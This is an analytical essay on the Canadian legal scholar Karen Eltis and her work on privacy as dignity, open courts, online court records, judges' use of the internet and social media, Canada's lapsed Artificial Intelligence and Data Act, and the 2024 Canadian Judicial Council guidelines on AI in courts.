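# Karen Eltis on AI, courts, privacy and Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

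## Who Karen Eltis is and why she ties privacy to dignity

Karen Eltis is a Canadian legal scholar who writes about how digital technology affects courts, privacy and democratic institutions. She is a full professor in the Civil Law Section of the University of Ottawa's law faculty, and the university's *Karen Eltis* page lists her specialities as AI law and cyberlaw from a comparative perspective. She mostly compares two Canadian legal traditions. Quebec's private law rests on a civil code of French descent, while the other provinces follow the common law, which English judges developed case by case. Eltis earned degrees in both at McGill University in Montreal. She also holds master's degrees in law from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Columbia, according to the biography *Karen Eltis* from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation.

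Eltis clerked for Aharon Barak, chief justice of the Supreme Court of Israel, and worked on international disputes as a litigation associate in New York, according to the author's note to her book *Courts, Litigants, and the Digital Age* (2016). She later served as senior adviser to the National Judicial Institute, which trains judges in Canada, where she worked on technology, ethics and the coexistence of Canada's two legal traditions. She has also taught at Columbia and been affiliated with Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In 2024 she co-wrote the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines on AI in the courts.

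Long before that, she had worked out an account of privacy in four articles published between 2008 and 2016. She holds that privacy protects people's dignity, and in particular their power to shape how others see them. Many lawyers treat it instead as protection for a place, a secret or a possession. The difference affects what a court should do with a file that contains somebody's medical history.

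### Open courts and independent judges

Much of her argument concerns the open-court principle, the rule that hearings and court records are public unless a judge has a strong reason to restrict them. In *Sherman Estate v. Donovan* (2021), the Supreme Court of Canada traced the rule to the constitutional guarantee of free expression. Reporters may publish what they find in hearings and records, and this openness helps keep the justice system fair and accountable. People who dislike the exposure usually have to accept it. When Eltis wrote her main article on the subject, in 2011, a judge who wanted to depart from the rule had to apply the Dagenais/Mentuck test, named after Supreme Court decisions of 1994 and 2001. The judge had to find that an order was necessary to prevent a serious risk to the administration of justice, that no reasonable alternative would do, and that the benefits outweighed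 the harm to free expression and to a fair and public trial.

Judicial independence is the freedom of each judge, and of the courts as an institution, from control by government or private parties. In *The Judicial System in the Digital Age* (2011), Eltis shows how the use of computers in courts raised new questions about this independence. In 2001, administrators in the United States installed software to monitor what federal judges did online, and judges protested that this breached the separation of powers. In a Canadian survey from the same year, 33 per cent of respondents said that someone monitored internet use by judges or their staff, and only 14 per cent said that judges or staff had any part in the monitoring. In 2002, the Canadian Judicial Council ruled out all monitoring of content, including e-mail, drafts and legal research. Government-owned servers raise a similar worry, since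 the government is often a party to the cases.

Control of records also connects judicial independence to privacy in her work. A court that posts a document and cannot get it back has lost some of its authority over its own proceedings.

### Two ideas of privacy

English judges first protected privacy through property law. *Semayne's Case* (1604) is the source of the saying that a man's home is his castle, and in 1818 the Court of Chancery restricted the publication of a private letter because it considered the letter property. American lawyers usually begin with Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, whose 1890 article *The Right to Privacy* gave rise to a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can sue. The popular summary of that right is "the right to be left alone". Common-law judges now tend to ask how much privacy a person could reasonably expect, and some also ask whether a reasonable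 person would find the intrusion highly offensive. In Ontario's leading case, *Jones v. Tsige*, a bank employee had looked into the records of her partner's former spouse at least 174 times in four years. The Court of Appeal allowed the claim because it found the invasion intentional, unjustified and highly offensive, as Russell Brown recounts in a paper on privacy and tort law.

Lawyers in the civil-law tradition start from personality rights, which protect a person's dignity, reputation, image and private life as attributes of the person. Quebec's Civil Code declares them inalienable. Eltis borrows the Quebec jurist Adrian Popovici's formula that personality rights concern *être* (being), while property concerns *avoir* (having). A person can hold these rights without owning property or being in a private place. In *Aubry v. Éditions Vice-Versa* (1998), for instance, the Supreme Court applied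 Quebec law and held a magazine liable for printing a photograph of a teenager without her consent, although she had been sitting in public view.

In *Can the Reasonable Person Still Be "Highly Offended"?*, Eltis (2008) argued that the common-law privacy standard undermines itself. If judges protect only the privacy that people reasonably expect, each intrusion people get used to lowers that expectation and makes the next intrusion lawful. If judges define privacy as seclusion, technology shrinks the area in which anyone can claim to be secluded. A right that belongs to the person does not shrink in this way, so she recommended that common-law judges learn from it.

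A fair reply is that the reasoning is circular only if "expectation" means what people have come to put up with, and a judge can instead read it as what they are entitled to expect. The Supreme Court of Canada did so for police searches in *R. v. Tessling* (2004), calling the expectation of privacy a normative standard. Eltis's contrast between traditions is also broad. She grants in a later article that the United States, Britain and Canada each protect privacy differently, and that she set those differences aside to make the comparison possible.

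### From the registry to the search engine

Eltis argues that putting court files online changes what "public" means, even though the files were public long before the internet. The law let everyone read the paper files, but hardly anyone went to the trouble. American judges call this "practical obscurity". Online, the same files reach an unlimited audience, much of it anonymous.

The court also loses control of what it publishes. Her best illustration is an Israeli case in which a man who kept his sexual orientation secret sued a dating site. He alleged that a former lover had posted under his pseudonym, revealing his identity and spreading falsehoods about his HIV status, and that the site would not delete the posts. The court system automatically published his pleadings, which repeated these details. The judge ordered them removed from the decision as soon as the man's lawyer asked, but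 copies of the first version were already circulating and nobody could trace them. Even timely redaction can fail, because in a small town the circumstances alone may identify a person.

Some people read court files with bad intentions. In an American drug case, a defendant named Stewart agreed to testify against the others, and his plea agreement went into PACER, the federal courts' online records service. It soon appeared on a website that claimed to have exposed more than 4,300 informants and undercover agents. His co-defendants pasted the material on utility poles and windshields in his neighbourhood and mailed it to residents.

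Eltis also doubts that more data means more transparency. A search engine gathers fragments, some false or irrelevant, into what looks like a portrait of a person. Lawyers for a Palestinian asylum seeker in Scotland looked up Lady Cosgrove, the judge who had ruled against their client, and found that she belonged to an association of Jewish jurists. They accused her of bias without pointing to any in the decision, and the courts rejected the claim. In Canada, a student named Al Telbani challenged his place on the no-fly list. The government withheld its evidence from him, while the court published his personal information despite his request for anonymity.

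From these cases she draws her central claim about courts, that protecting privacy can improve access to them. People who fear humiliation or retaliation may decide not to sue or testify, and a court they avoid is less open in the sense that matters most. She does not dispute that openness comes first, but she objects to judges treating every protection of privacy as making courts less open. The mechanism is plausible, though she supports it with cases and does not count how many people stay away.

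A court file can show how the two ideas of privacy differ. Suppose a woman sues a former partner for infecting her with a sexually transmitted disease he had concealed. Her claim sets out the diagnosis, the treatment and a good deal of sexual history. While the file is only on paper, a stranger has to know about the case, go to the courthouse and ask for it. Under either idea of privacy, a judge would probably leave the file open to the public, but the reasons would differ. A judge who thinks in terms of reasonable expectations would say that she can expect little privacy in a document she filed in open court, and that nobody has entered her home or taken her property. If the judge thinks in terms of personality rights instead, the reason would be that she keeps her right to a private life when she sues, but the intrusion is slight and open justice justifies it.

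Now the court puts the file online, and a landlord or employer who searches her name finds it within seconds. The judge who relies on expectations of privacy has, if anything, less reason to help her than before, because people know that such files turn up in searches. For the judge who relies on personality rights, her right is unchanged but the injury is far larger, because for years her diagnosis may be the first thing strangers learn about her, without any context. That judge has a reason to replace her name with initials and keep the allegations and the ruling public.

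Both judges are simplifications. Courts decide requests for anonymity under the open-court test, not tort law, and common-law judges already have the discretion to grant them. Eltis knows this but complains that these judges are slow to use that discretion.

The example is based on a 2007 Quebec case, *JL c. AN*. The plaintiff asked the court to remove identifying details but did not request a publication ban. The court refused because it considered hers an ordinary civil claim, not a family matter, and so not exceptional enough for a ban. Operators of legal databases found the facts so troubling that they redacted the decision voluntarily. Eltis also cites a 1992 ruling in which Quebec's Court of Appeal would not let a haemophiliac with HIV sue under a pseudonym. Both cases support her view of the harm, but they do not fit her explanation of it well. She attributes judges' reluctance at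 least partly to a narrow common-law idea of privacy, yet these were Quebec courts, whose judges work with personality rights every day. The weight that judges across Canada give to open courts may explain more than the legal tradition does.

### The right to be forgotten

The same concern with reputation and context led Eltis to the right to be forgotten. In *Google Spain v. Costeja González* (2014), the European Court of Justice held that a person can require a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name, although the original pages stay online. This applies where the information is inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant and the public interest does not justify keeping the links.

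Eltis had taken up the idea three years earlier in *Breaking Through the "Tower of Babel"* (2011), arguing that people who share their lives online want others to see them as they present themselves, rather than to hide. *The Anglo-American/Continental Privacy Divide?* (2016) developed this with the case of Hugo Guidotti Russo, a plastic surgeon in Spain. He had settled a dispute with a patient over a breast operation more than twenty years before, but lurid reports of it still came up ahead of everything else about him. Zick Rubin, a former psychology professor, had a different problem. A website listed him as dead, corrected the entry when he complained, and then restored the error because a reference book supported it.

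She accepts that the problem is real but thinks the European court chose a poor remedy. It left Google to weigh privacy against free expression, which is a judge's job, with little guidance. She feared that the approach would spread. In *Equustek v. Google*, British Columbia's Court of Appeal cited *Costeja* when it upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from its results worldwide. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order in 2017. Her deeper objection is that the European right treats people as owners of their data, when the civil-law tradition had long offered a more suitable alternative.

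She proposes instead a right to form one's own identity and to control how others perceive it. On this view, people are harmed when they lose meaningful control over whether information gives a true picture of them. A court would ask whether search results distort who someone is, and would weigh that against free expression case by case, as Canadian judges do when rights conflict. The right carries a duty not to expose one's own information needlessly. She finds a model in France, where the highest court ruled in 2001 that employers could not open employees' private e-mails but gave no test for telling which ones were private. In 2009 it made employees responsible for labelling them. Eltis also urged Canadian policymakers to base privacy on identity, not on property or procedure, in *The Anglo-American / Continental Privacy Divide?* (2016), a submission to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada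 with the same title as the article.

*Costeja* may not rest on ownership. The European court relied on data-protection law and on the fundamental rights to private life and to the protection of personal data. The legal scholar Rolf Weber, whom Eltis quotes with approval, says that the right to be forgotten already belongs among personality rights. If so, her proposal is closer to the European one than she suggests, and the two differ mainly in who decides and how much weight free expression gets.

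### Objections, and the Supreme Court of Canada

Eltis concedes that dignity can look like an obscure basis for a legal right, but argues that the duties make it workable because they set out what individuals, and those who use their information, must each do. The duties help with a careless post on social media, but they are less useful to a plaintiff, who cannot sue without saying what happened to her. They also do not give a judge a way to distinguish facts that affect a person's dignity from those that are merely embarrassing.

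Critics also fear that privacy will shield the powerful. Simon Hughes, then a British justice minister, attacked the European ruling by citing politicians who might want to delete findings about their expenses. The worry is reasonable in Russo's case, since a future patient might well want to know about the operation, and Eltis allows that Russo may have been negligent. She proposes balancing the interests, and quotes a French Senate report, according to which the right to be forgotten does not let people rewrite their personal history. But this leaves the difficult decision to the judge, who still needs a threshold.

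Canada's Supreme Court has since set one in a judgment that cites her. The University of Ottawa lists three of the Court's decisions that cite her work, and their relevance to her theory varies widely.

In *A.B. v. Bragg* (2012), a case close to Eltis's concerns, a fifteen-year-old girl asked to remain anonymous while seeking to make an internet provider reveal who had created a fake Facebook profile of her. The Canadian Media Lawyers Association explains in *A.B. v Bragg Communications Inc* (2012) that the Court agreed without proof of specific harm to her, inferring harm from her age and the nature of cyberbullying. Because her name was protected, the Court saw no need to ban publication of the other details. CIPPIC, an internet-policy clinic that intervened in the case, says in *A.B. v. Bragg Communications, 2012 SCC 46, (Anonymity in Judicial Proceedings)* that anonymity allows victims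 of cyberbullying to use the courts, which is Eltis's argument about access. Her 2011 article is listed among the authorities in the copy of the judgment posted by LawWeb (2012), but that doesn't mean the Court agreed with her theory. It could decide the case on a child's vulnerability without any general account of privacy.

*Québec v. 9147-0732 Québec inc.* (2020) has much less to do with privacy. The Court held that a corporation cannot claim the constitutional protection against cruel and unusual punishment, because that protection exists to protect human dignity. The case did not concern court files, and neither the University of Ottawa nor CIFAR identifies which of Eltis's writings the judges cited, so it is weak evidence that she influenced privacy law.

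The most important case is *Sherman Estate*, which arose after Barry and Honey Sherman, a prominent Toronto couple, were found dead in their home in December 2017. The trustees of their estates asked for the probate files to be sealed, and the *Toronto Star* and one of its journalists opposed the request. The Supreme Court of Canada restated the test for such orders in three parts: openness must pose a serious risk to an important public interest, the order must be necessary because reasonable alternatives would not prevent the risk, and its benefits must outweigh its harms. The judges refused to count privacy in general as such an interest, because so many cases put someone's privacy at risk that openness would no longer be the rule. They accepted a narrower form of privacy, the protection of dignity, which they described as involving "the right to present core aspects of oneself to others".

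That is very close to Eltis's language of identity and self-portrayal, and the Court lists both her 2011 article and her book among its authorities. It also lists David Matheson's essay *Dignity and Selective Self-Presentation*, so the idea had more than one possible source. The judges still treat privacy as an exception to openness that the person seeking it must justify, a rule Eltis wanted to soften. The information must be intimate enough to strike at someone's "biographical core", and the judge must then ask how widely it has already spread and how likely it is to spread further. McCarthy Tétrault, a Canadian law firm, read the decision as allowing privacy to limit openness only in exceptional circumstances.

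The trustees lost because nothing in the probate files was especially private, and even if it had been, the Court thought a publication ban would probably have been enough. The woman with the medical file would have a much stronger case under the same test. Her diagnosis and sexual history are among the most intimate kinds of information, a searchable file would spread them widely, and replacing her name with initials would still let the public follow almost everything else.

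## Courts and judges on the internet, 2012 to 2022

Eltis brought her work on courts together in *Courts, Litigants and the Digital Age*, which Irwin Law published in 2012, with a second edition in 2016. The first of its seven chapters is an overview. The next three cover judges who do their own research online, electronic court records, and people who are identified even though a court removed their names. The last three cover litigants who search for information about their judge, judges on Facebook, and jurors who go online during a trial. The chapters on records extend her argument about privacy and open courts. Most of the others concern impartiality. Judges and jurors should decide cases on what the parties put before them, and the public should be able to believe that they did.

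The second edition keeps the same chapters in the same order and adds material on the right to be forgotten, online intimidation, freedom of digital speech and the anonymity of litigants. In the *Preface*, Eltis explains that the law had changed quickly. Less than four years earlier, it had been hard to find courts that acknowledged losses from a breach of privacy, but by 2016 people in Canada were regularly suing over them.

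### Judges who look things up

Eltis calls her second chapter "A Body of Precedent Written on the Wind?" because judges and lawyers now cite web pages that may not last. A link may stop working (link rot), or it may still work but lead to content that has changed (reference rot), which a reader may not notice. In an interview with Canadian Lawyer (2014), Eltis cited a press report that 49 per cent of the links in United States Supreme Court decisions were dead. The Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain put the figure for the *Harvard Law Review* since 1999 at 75 per cent. Rates depend heavily on which links are counted. *Perma*, a Harvard study of legal citations (2014), warns against generalising from an earlier survey by the Chesapeake group of law libraries, because archivists had picked the surveyed documents for their lasting relevance, while legal scholars often cite news sites and personal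 pages.

A reader who cannot open a source cannot check the reasoning that depends on it, and in a common-law system later judges may have to follow that reasoning. Eltis advises lawyers to choose stable sources and to attach a PDF copy of any page they cite. Because anyone can alter a screenshot of a Facebook page or a printed e-mail, she also warns them not to rely on either without checking the metadata, which records when and how a file was made or changed.

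She told the magazine that the internet "isn't as permanent as we think" less than three months after publishing an article that called online information mostly indelible. Both can be true, because people copy a humiliating judgment that interests them, while few people copy a government pamphlet before the department redesigns its website. Courts therefore cannot withdraw a judgment they regret publishing or count on finding an online source they cited.

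A judge's own research raises a more serious problem than a dead link. Suppose a cyclist sues a driver over a collision at a junction. The driver says a hedge hid the stop sign, the cyclist denies it, and neither has filed a photograph. That evening the judge opens a mapping site, finds a street-level picture that clearly shows the sign, and decides not to believe the driver.

The judge has broken the rule against independent fact-finding. The driver never had the chance to point out that the mapping company took the picture in winter, when the hedge was bare. An exception called judicial notice lets a judge accept a fact without evidence. In *R. v. Find* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada confined it to facts that no reasonable person would dispute, or that anyone can verify at once from a source of indisputable accuracy. The name of the street would qualify, but the height of a hedge on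 a particular day would not. The American Bar Association took a similar position in an ethics opinion on judges' internet research, which the law firm Jones Day (2019) discusses in a paper for lawyers.

The search also affects the appeal, because the company may have replaced the picture by the time an appeal court looks at the site. It affects the judge's independence too, because her browser has kept a record of her deliberations. In *Does Avoiding Judicial Isolation Outweigh the Risks* (2014), Eltis predicted that parties would object to such searches or demand to see them, asking whether the judge had spent enough time on the case, typed a poor query or looked up the litigant.

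Eltis does not want judges to stay offline, because the internet can help them understand unfamiliar science and technology. In her 2014 article she raises the problem of factual research but gives judges no procedure for it. Her advice about sources would help with part of the hedge case, because a dated copy of the picture would let the appeal court see what the judge saw. But the driver still could not have answered it. The judge should have asked the lawyers in open court whether they wanted to file evidence about the hedge. Since the judge has already looked, she has to tell them, put the copy on the record and hear their response.

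*When the Mountain Goes to Mohammed*, an American law review article (2014), argues more firmly that judges' research into the facts of a particular case makes the justice system less reliable and undermines due process. The article deals separately with "legislative facts", the general facts, such as whether reflective clothing prevents accidents, that judges use when they shape a legal rule. Researching these has its own risks, but judges have always done some of it.

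Eltis tells a story about Susan Criss, a judge in Texas. A lawyer asked Criss to postpone a case, citing the death of the lawyer's father. Criss checked the lawyer's Facebook page and found a week of posts about drinking and parties. Eltis uses the story to warn against careless posting, but it also shows why judges are tempted to do their own research, since Criss caught a lie. Her search was safer than the one about the hedge because it concerned the timetable, not who should win, and the lawyer was there to explain herself.

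Jurors can make the same mistake, and others are less likely to notice. A judge gives reasons, in which an appeal court may spot a fact that no witness mentioned, but Canadian jurors give none, and the Criminal Code generally forbids them to reveal their deliberations. Eltis's seventh chapter is about jurors' social networking and online research, which she thinks undermine the jury system.

### Why removing names may not be enough

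Courts and tribunals have been eager to put their decisions online. In *"De-anonymization" and "Re-anonymization"*, Eltis calls this a sincere but sometimes misguided effort to improve access. The Canadian Judicial Council encouraged the practice, and Quebec required public bodies that decide disputes to send their reasoned decisions to the Société québécoise d'information juridique, the province's legal publisher, for distribution.

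Courts usually protect people's privacy by replacing their names with initials. Eltis argues that this rests on an assumption that no longer holds, because readers can combine what remains in a decision with information they find elsewhere. The woman who sued her former partner over an infection might appear only as "J.L.", but if the judgment also gives her age, her job as a school nurse, the town and the month the couple separated, a colleague could quickly recognise her. People who prepare statistical databases can reduce this risk by giving age ranges instead of birthdays or by dropping unusual entries. Judges are less free to do so, because the decision often depends on those details. Initials still protect her from the most common danger, a stranger searching for her name online, but much less from someone who already knows her.

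Eltis told Canadian Lawyer that many lawyers were advising clients not to pursue employment disputes because tribunals immediately put their decisions online. This is some second-hand evidence for her claim that exposure keeps people out of court.

### Judges on social media

Litigants also look up their judges online. Eltis worries that membership in a cultural or religious association, once unremarkable, can now look like evidence of bias, as in the Scottish case of Lady Cosgrove. If judges respond by giving up such ties, they lose some of their freedom of association, and judges from minority communities may lose the most. But the challenge to Lady Cosgrove failed, so the harm in that case came from the accusation, not from a change in the legal test for bias.

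Another of her examples has aged badly, because it now shows that publicity can reveal something people ought to know about a judge as well as mislead them. In 2008 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that Alex Kozinski, an American federal judge then presiding over an obscenity trial, had sexually explicit images on a publicly accessible website. He withdrew and declared a mistrial. Eltis presents him largely as the victim of a story that spread too fast to correct, and repeats his wife's explanation that the videos were their son's jokes. Kozinski retired in 2017 after several women accused him of sexual misconduct. Some of them said he had shown them pornography in his chambers.

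Some judges have harmed themselves by what they posted online. Mike Maggio, a judge in Arkansas, dropped out of an election for a higher court after admitting that he had posted racist and sexist comments under a pseudonym. In France, two magistrates exchanged jokes on Twitter during a serious criminal trial. One boasted of having made a witness cry, and someone also tweeted that they had not been listening for the past two hours. An Ontario judge mocked a colleague on Facebook for giving a woman with cancer a lighter sentence, then retired in late 2014 before a disciplinary hearing could take place, according to the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Right here waiting for you*. Eltis attributes such lapses to the "online disinhibition effect", the tendency to write things online that one would never say in public.

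In 2012 Eltis advised judges to stay off social media, where possible, until clearer guidelines existed. She suggested a private network for judges and their families as a partial substitute. Two years later she still thought abstention was best but no longer thought courts should demand it. Many judges were already online. In a 2012 survey of American courts, 46.1 per cent used social media, and most of those used Facebook. A ban would cut judges off from the communities they serve. It might also violate their freedom of expression, since an American appeal court had held in *Bland v. Roberts* (2013) that a Facebook "like" is protected speech.

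The constitutional part of this argument is weaker than the practical part. Eltis relies on *Bland*, which was about a sheriff who dismissed employees for supporting his election opponent, and on a German ruling that treated internet access as essential to daily life but concerned compensation for an interrupted service. Judges already accept limits on their speech that would be unlawful for most other people, and she concedes that the cases raise different considerations.

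Her new position was close to the one professional bodies were reaching. In 2013 the American Bar Association allowed judges to use social media with care, and an Israeli committee did much the same but told judges to avoid befriending lawyers. England let judges blog if they did not identify themselves as judges. Judicature's *The Troubles of the Social Judge* reports that every American advisory opinion on the question has approved of judges using social media, with many caveats. It also counts at least ten public discipline cases since 2013.

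Eltis recommended mandatory training and restrictions that go no further than impartiality and independence require. She wanted judges to learn to hide their profiles from search engines, prevent others from tagging them, avoid outside apps, share little, and watch what relatives and former colleagues post about them. Her advice on drafting the rules is harder to follow. She complained that existing guidance cryptically told judges to use their discretion, and she wanted rules that were far clearer but also abstract enough to survive changes in technology. A rule against judges befriending lawyers who appear before them is clear and will probably last, but one about privacy settings may be out of date within a year.

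### When judges come under attack

In the 2014 article, Eltis left open the problem that false stories about judges spread quickly, while judges usually cannot reply because their duty of reserve requires them to keep out of public controversy. She returned to it in 2018 in an article on judicial expression and online intimidation, written with the Israeli judge Yigal Mersel. According to *Less Is More?*, a summary on the Canadian legal website Slaw, they argue that judges have a duty to speak out in defence of judicial institutions and the rule of law.

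Eltis and Mersel question the traditional view that judges speak only through their judgments and that others will defend them. They doubt that judges can always rely on lawyers, academics, politicians and journalists for that defence. They add that judgments are too long and technical to win public trust, since most people learn about the courts from the news and social media.

This differs considerably from telling judges to stay off Facebook, but the two positions are compatible, because a judge can avoid casual posting and still answer a campaign of threats. However, a judge who replies to a critic may later have to hear that critic's case, and the reply can draw more attention to the attack. A statement from a chief justice or a judicial council would largely avoid these problems. Slaw's contributor would trust judges to use common sense, discretion and temperance, the sort of guidance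 Eltis had found too vague in 2014.

### The pandemic and after

In 2020 the pandemic forced courts to adopt in weeks technology they had resisted for years. The Canadian Bar Association set up a task force on the consequences, and in February 2021 it published *No Turning Back*, a report with 18 recommendations. Eltis was its contributing editor, so the recommendations are the association's, not hers alone. The task force urged courts to coordinate their use of technology, protect sensitive data and look abroad for ideas, including to an institute in The Hague that works on legal innovation. It also cautioned courts not to neglect fairness in their enthusiasm for technology.

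Eltis said in the Canadian Bar Association's podcast *Transforming our courts using technology* (October 2022) that she was glad the resistance had gone but feared that courts had swung from one extreme to the other. Remote hearings spare people a day off work and can be less daunting than a courtroom, especially for people with disabilities. They also lose some of the solemnity of appearing before a judge, which matters most in criminal cases. She wanted courts to choose the format by the kind of case, with particular care for older people and those without a lawyer, and said that family law still needed much work.

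Eltis worried most about the courts' dependence on commercial platforms. A company that earns money from data may run the video link, store the files and set the terms, which she saw as a risk to judicial independence. An older concern of hers was that administrators can use case-management software to track each judge's productivity. Courts also hold a "treasure trove of information" for hackers. She thought courts should share security standards but keep their own practices in other matters, and that judges needed enough training not to leave every technical decision to the IT staff.

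Eltis feared a two-tier system of justice in which only people who can pay get a judge and the rest have to use an app. She would assign cases by the type of dispute instead. Software can help with small claims or traffic cases, most of which a simple rule can settle, and she praised British Columbia's online dispute resolution. Software is poorly suited to cases where a judge needs discretion to depart from precedent, as in the Persons Case, in which the courts had to decide whether women were "persons" who could sit in the Senate. A program that followed earlier decisions would have excluded them.

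Eltis cited the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people value a fair procedure even when they have to wait or end up losing. Yves Faguy, the podcast's host, countered that waiting is not an option for many people. He also doubted that courts could build their own platforms, and mentioned Phoenix, the federal payroll system whose failures left many public servants with the wrong pay. A bad public system could make justice even harder to reach than it was under a paper-based one.

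Eltis accepted much of this. She called cost the most important problem in the justice system, but argued that courts using free software would still have to pay later for any data breach or finding of bias. She also agreed that courts would find it extremely difficult to build platforms alone. She hoped that democratic countries would eventually develop them together, and said that in the meantime courts could attach conditions to what they buy.

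That is a good argument against careless buying, but it does not fully answer Faguy, because delay can also defeat a right. Canada's constitution guarantees anyone charged with an offence a trial within a reasonable time, and in *R. v. Jordan* (2016) the Supreme Court set ceilings of 18 and 30 months, depending on the court, above which judges presume that a prosecution has taken too long. Tyler's finding does little for someone who never files a claim because a lawyer costs too much, and for that person a second-tier remedy may be better than none. Sorting disputes by type helps with parking fines and unpaid invoices, but it helps less in a custody case, where a parent may have no lawyer and needs the kind of discretion that Eltis wants to keep with human judges.

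## AI in the courts and the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, 2022 to 2026

In June 2022, while Canadian courts were still adjusting to the technology they had adopted during the pandemic, the federal government introduced Bill C-27. Part 3 was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which would have been Canada's first general law on AI. It mainly covered companies that design, supply or run AI systems across provincial or national borders.

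Most of AIDA's duties concerned "high-impact" systems. The company responsible for one would have had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor the results, keep records and publish a description of the system. It would also have had to tell the minister of innovation if the system caused material harm or was likely to. According to the Library of Parliament, the minister could have ordered a company to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

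The bill did not define "high-impact". Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, criticised the government in *Regulating AI in Canada* (2023) for leaving so much to later regulations. She pointed out that the minister who would enforce the act was also responsible for helping the AI industry grow. She wanted the government to scrap the bill and hold a proper consultation.

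In November 2023 the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed seven classes of high-impact system in a letter to a House of Commons committee (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023). Six covered hiring, access to services, biometrics, online content, health care and policing. The other covered AI that a court or administrative body uses in making a determination about a party. Champagne explained that these bodies have coercive power over people, and that software for predicting reoffending had reproduced the biases in historical data.

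The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025, before the committee had finished with it (Parliament of Canada, *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*, 2022). In *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) put much of the blame on poor consultation. The department held more than 300 invitation-only meetings on Bill C-27, only nine of them with civil society.

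In late 2026 Canada still has no general federal law on AI. Bill C-36, introduced in June 2026, would regulate automated decision-making as part of a new privacy law for the private sector, according to Global Legal Post's *Canada* (2026). Quebec already has rules on automated decisions that use personal information, and a Treasury Board directive covers the federal government's own automated decisions.

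### What Eltis has said about the bill

Eltis has said very little about AIDA in public. The University of Ottawa's *Need an expert?* page lists her among the experts journalists could call about the bill but includes no statement from her. *Canada's new AI measures*, by Bernard Rizk of the university's media office, lists her alongside Scassa but quotes only Scassa, who called the government's approach industry-friendly. Two colleagues from Eltis's section, Jennifer Quaid and Céline Castets-Renard, appeared before the House committee, according to openparliament.ca, but their testimony doesn't show what Eltis thinks of the bill.

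Eltis's only documented comment naming the bill is from the Canadian Bar Association's podcast of October 2022. She said that the federal privacy law for businesses was outdated, which was why Canada had Bill C-27 and AIDA, and that it was refreshing to see legal frameworks redrafted. She also warned that until lawmakers finished, an organisation's promise that it handled sensitive data "in accordance with the law" meant little. She welcomed reform in general, with privacy as her main example, but the comment doesn't show what she thought of AIDA's duties, its missing definition or the minister's powers.

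### Could Parliament have regulated AI in the courts?

A firmer statement appears in the *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (2024), which Eltis and legal technology specialist Martin Felsky prepared for the Canadian Judicial Council, the body of chief justices and associate chief justices of Canada's superior courts. The Canadian Judicial Council (2024) called the Guidelines "aspirational and advisory" and credited the drafting to its Technology Committee, so nobody can safely attribute a particular sentence to Eltis alone. Felsky and Eltis wrote in the first edition that it would need continuous updating, and Salyzyn (2026) reports in *Summarize This?* that the Council released an updated edition in October 2026.

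Guideline 1 of that first edition, on judicial independence, begins with the claim that Parliament cannot empower a state agency to oversee the use of AI "by and before constitutionally independent courts". The reasoning resembles Eltis's earlier objection to administrators monitoring judges' computers. Whoever controls the tools judges use to search, schedule or write can influence what they decide, so an agency that could inspect or forbid those tools would give the government a way to influence the courts.

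Felsky and Eltis cite no case for this claim. The Supreme Court supported part of it in *Valente* (1985), holding that judicial independence includes control over administrative matters that bear directly on judging, such as which judge hears which case. A federal agency that told a court what software to use for assigning judges would probably violate this. But the words "and before" also cover what lawyers and litigants do with AI. Law societies already use statutory powers to discipline lawyers for misleading a court, and courts remain independent. Guideline 3 itself requires courts to obey privacy, copyright and criminal law when they use AI.

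AIDA is also a poor example of the danger. Felsky and Eltis describe it as one of several instruments meant to regulate generative AI in government agencies and administrative decisions. That description fits the Treasury Board directive, but clause 3(1) of AIDA exempted federal government institutions (text in Deeth Williams Wall, *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*, 2023). Critics at the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy complained about this exemption in *AI oversight, accountability and protecting human rights*. But the exemption did not cover private suppliers. Champagne made clear in his letter that AIDA would apply to a high-impact system that a company sold across provincial or national borders for use by courts. The duties would have fallen mainly on the company.

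Suppose a company sells courts a program that estimates whether an accused person will turn up for trial. Under AIDA, the company would have had to assess the program for bias and tell the court about its limits. Judges could still ignore the estimate, so it's hard to call this oversight of the courts. But suppose the minister then ordered the company to withdraw the program while federal prosecutors were arguing bail cases in those courts. A member of the government would be deciding what information judges could use in cases the government wanted to win. The objection in Guideline 1 is strong in this case, and AIDA's lack of an independent regulator makes it stronger. A future law could avoid most of the problem by having an independent body set standards for products and leaving each court to decide whether to use a product.

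### The ban on delegation and the seven guidelines

Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video from patterns in its training data. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, for instance, write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Older court software follows rules that somebody wrote, so it can calculate a filing deadline but cannot draft a judgment. Because language models can draft one, Felsky and Eltis thought that the technology could change judging itself. They noted that some Canadian judges were already using such tools, and that others might be doing so without realising it because Google and Microsoft had built them into ordinary office programs.

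The first edition therefore opens by prohibiting judges from delegating decision-making authority to a law clerk, an assistant or a computer program, "regardless of their capabilities". Judges may still ask a clerk about the law, have someone proofread a draft, or use spell-checkers and dictation software.

The difficult cases lie in between. Suppose a judge decides for herself that a plaintiff should win, then asks a language model to write the reasons. Judges sometimes change their minds while writing because they find they cannot justify the result they had in mind. A language model can nearly always produce a plausible justification, so a judge who uses one may lose this check on her thinking. The ban does not settle how much of the drafting she may hand over.

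The seven guidelines cover how courts choose and use AI. Besides its claim about Parliament, Guideline 1 recommends that judges take part in choosing AI systems and that courts avoid relying too heavily on any proprietary one. Under Guideline 2, judges must use AI consistently with judicial ethics, including by watching for bias and making sure people with disabilities can use the tools. Guideline 3 requires courts to follow the law and to consider where a system's training data came from, since developers may have taken it without permission. Guideline 4 deals with security and Guideline 5 with explanations. Guideline 6 requires courts to assess an AI system's effects before introducing it, preferably through a pilot project, and to keep assessing them afterwards. Guideline 7 calls for training and technical support.

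In the earlier example of the woman who sued her former partner for infecting her, a judge who had written the judgment in French and needed an English version by morning might paste the draft into a free translation site. The draft would contain the woman's full name, her diagnosis and the outcome of the case.

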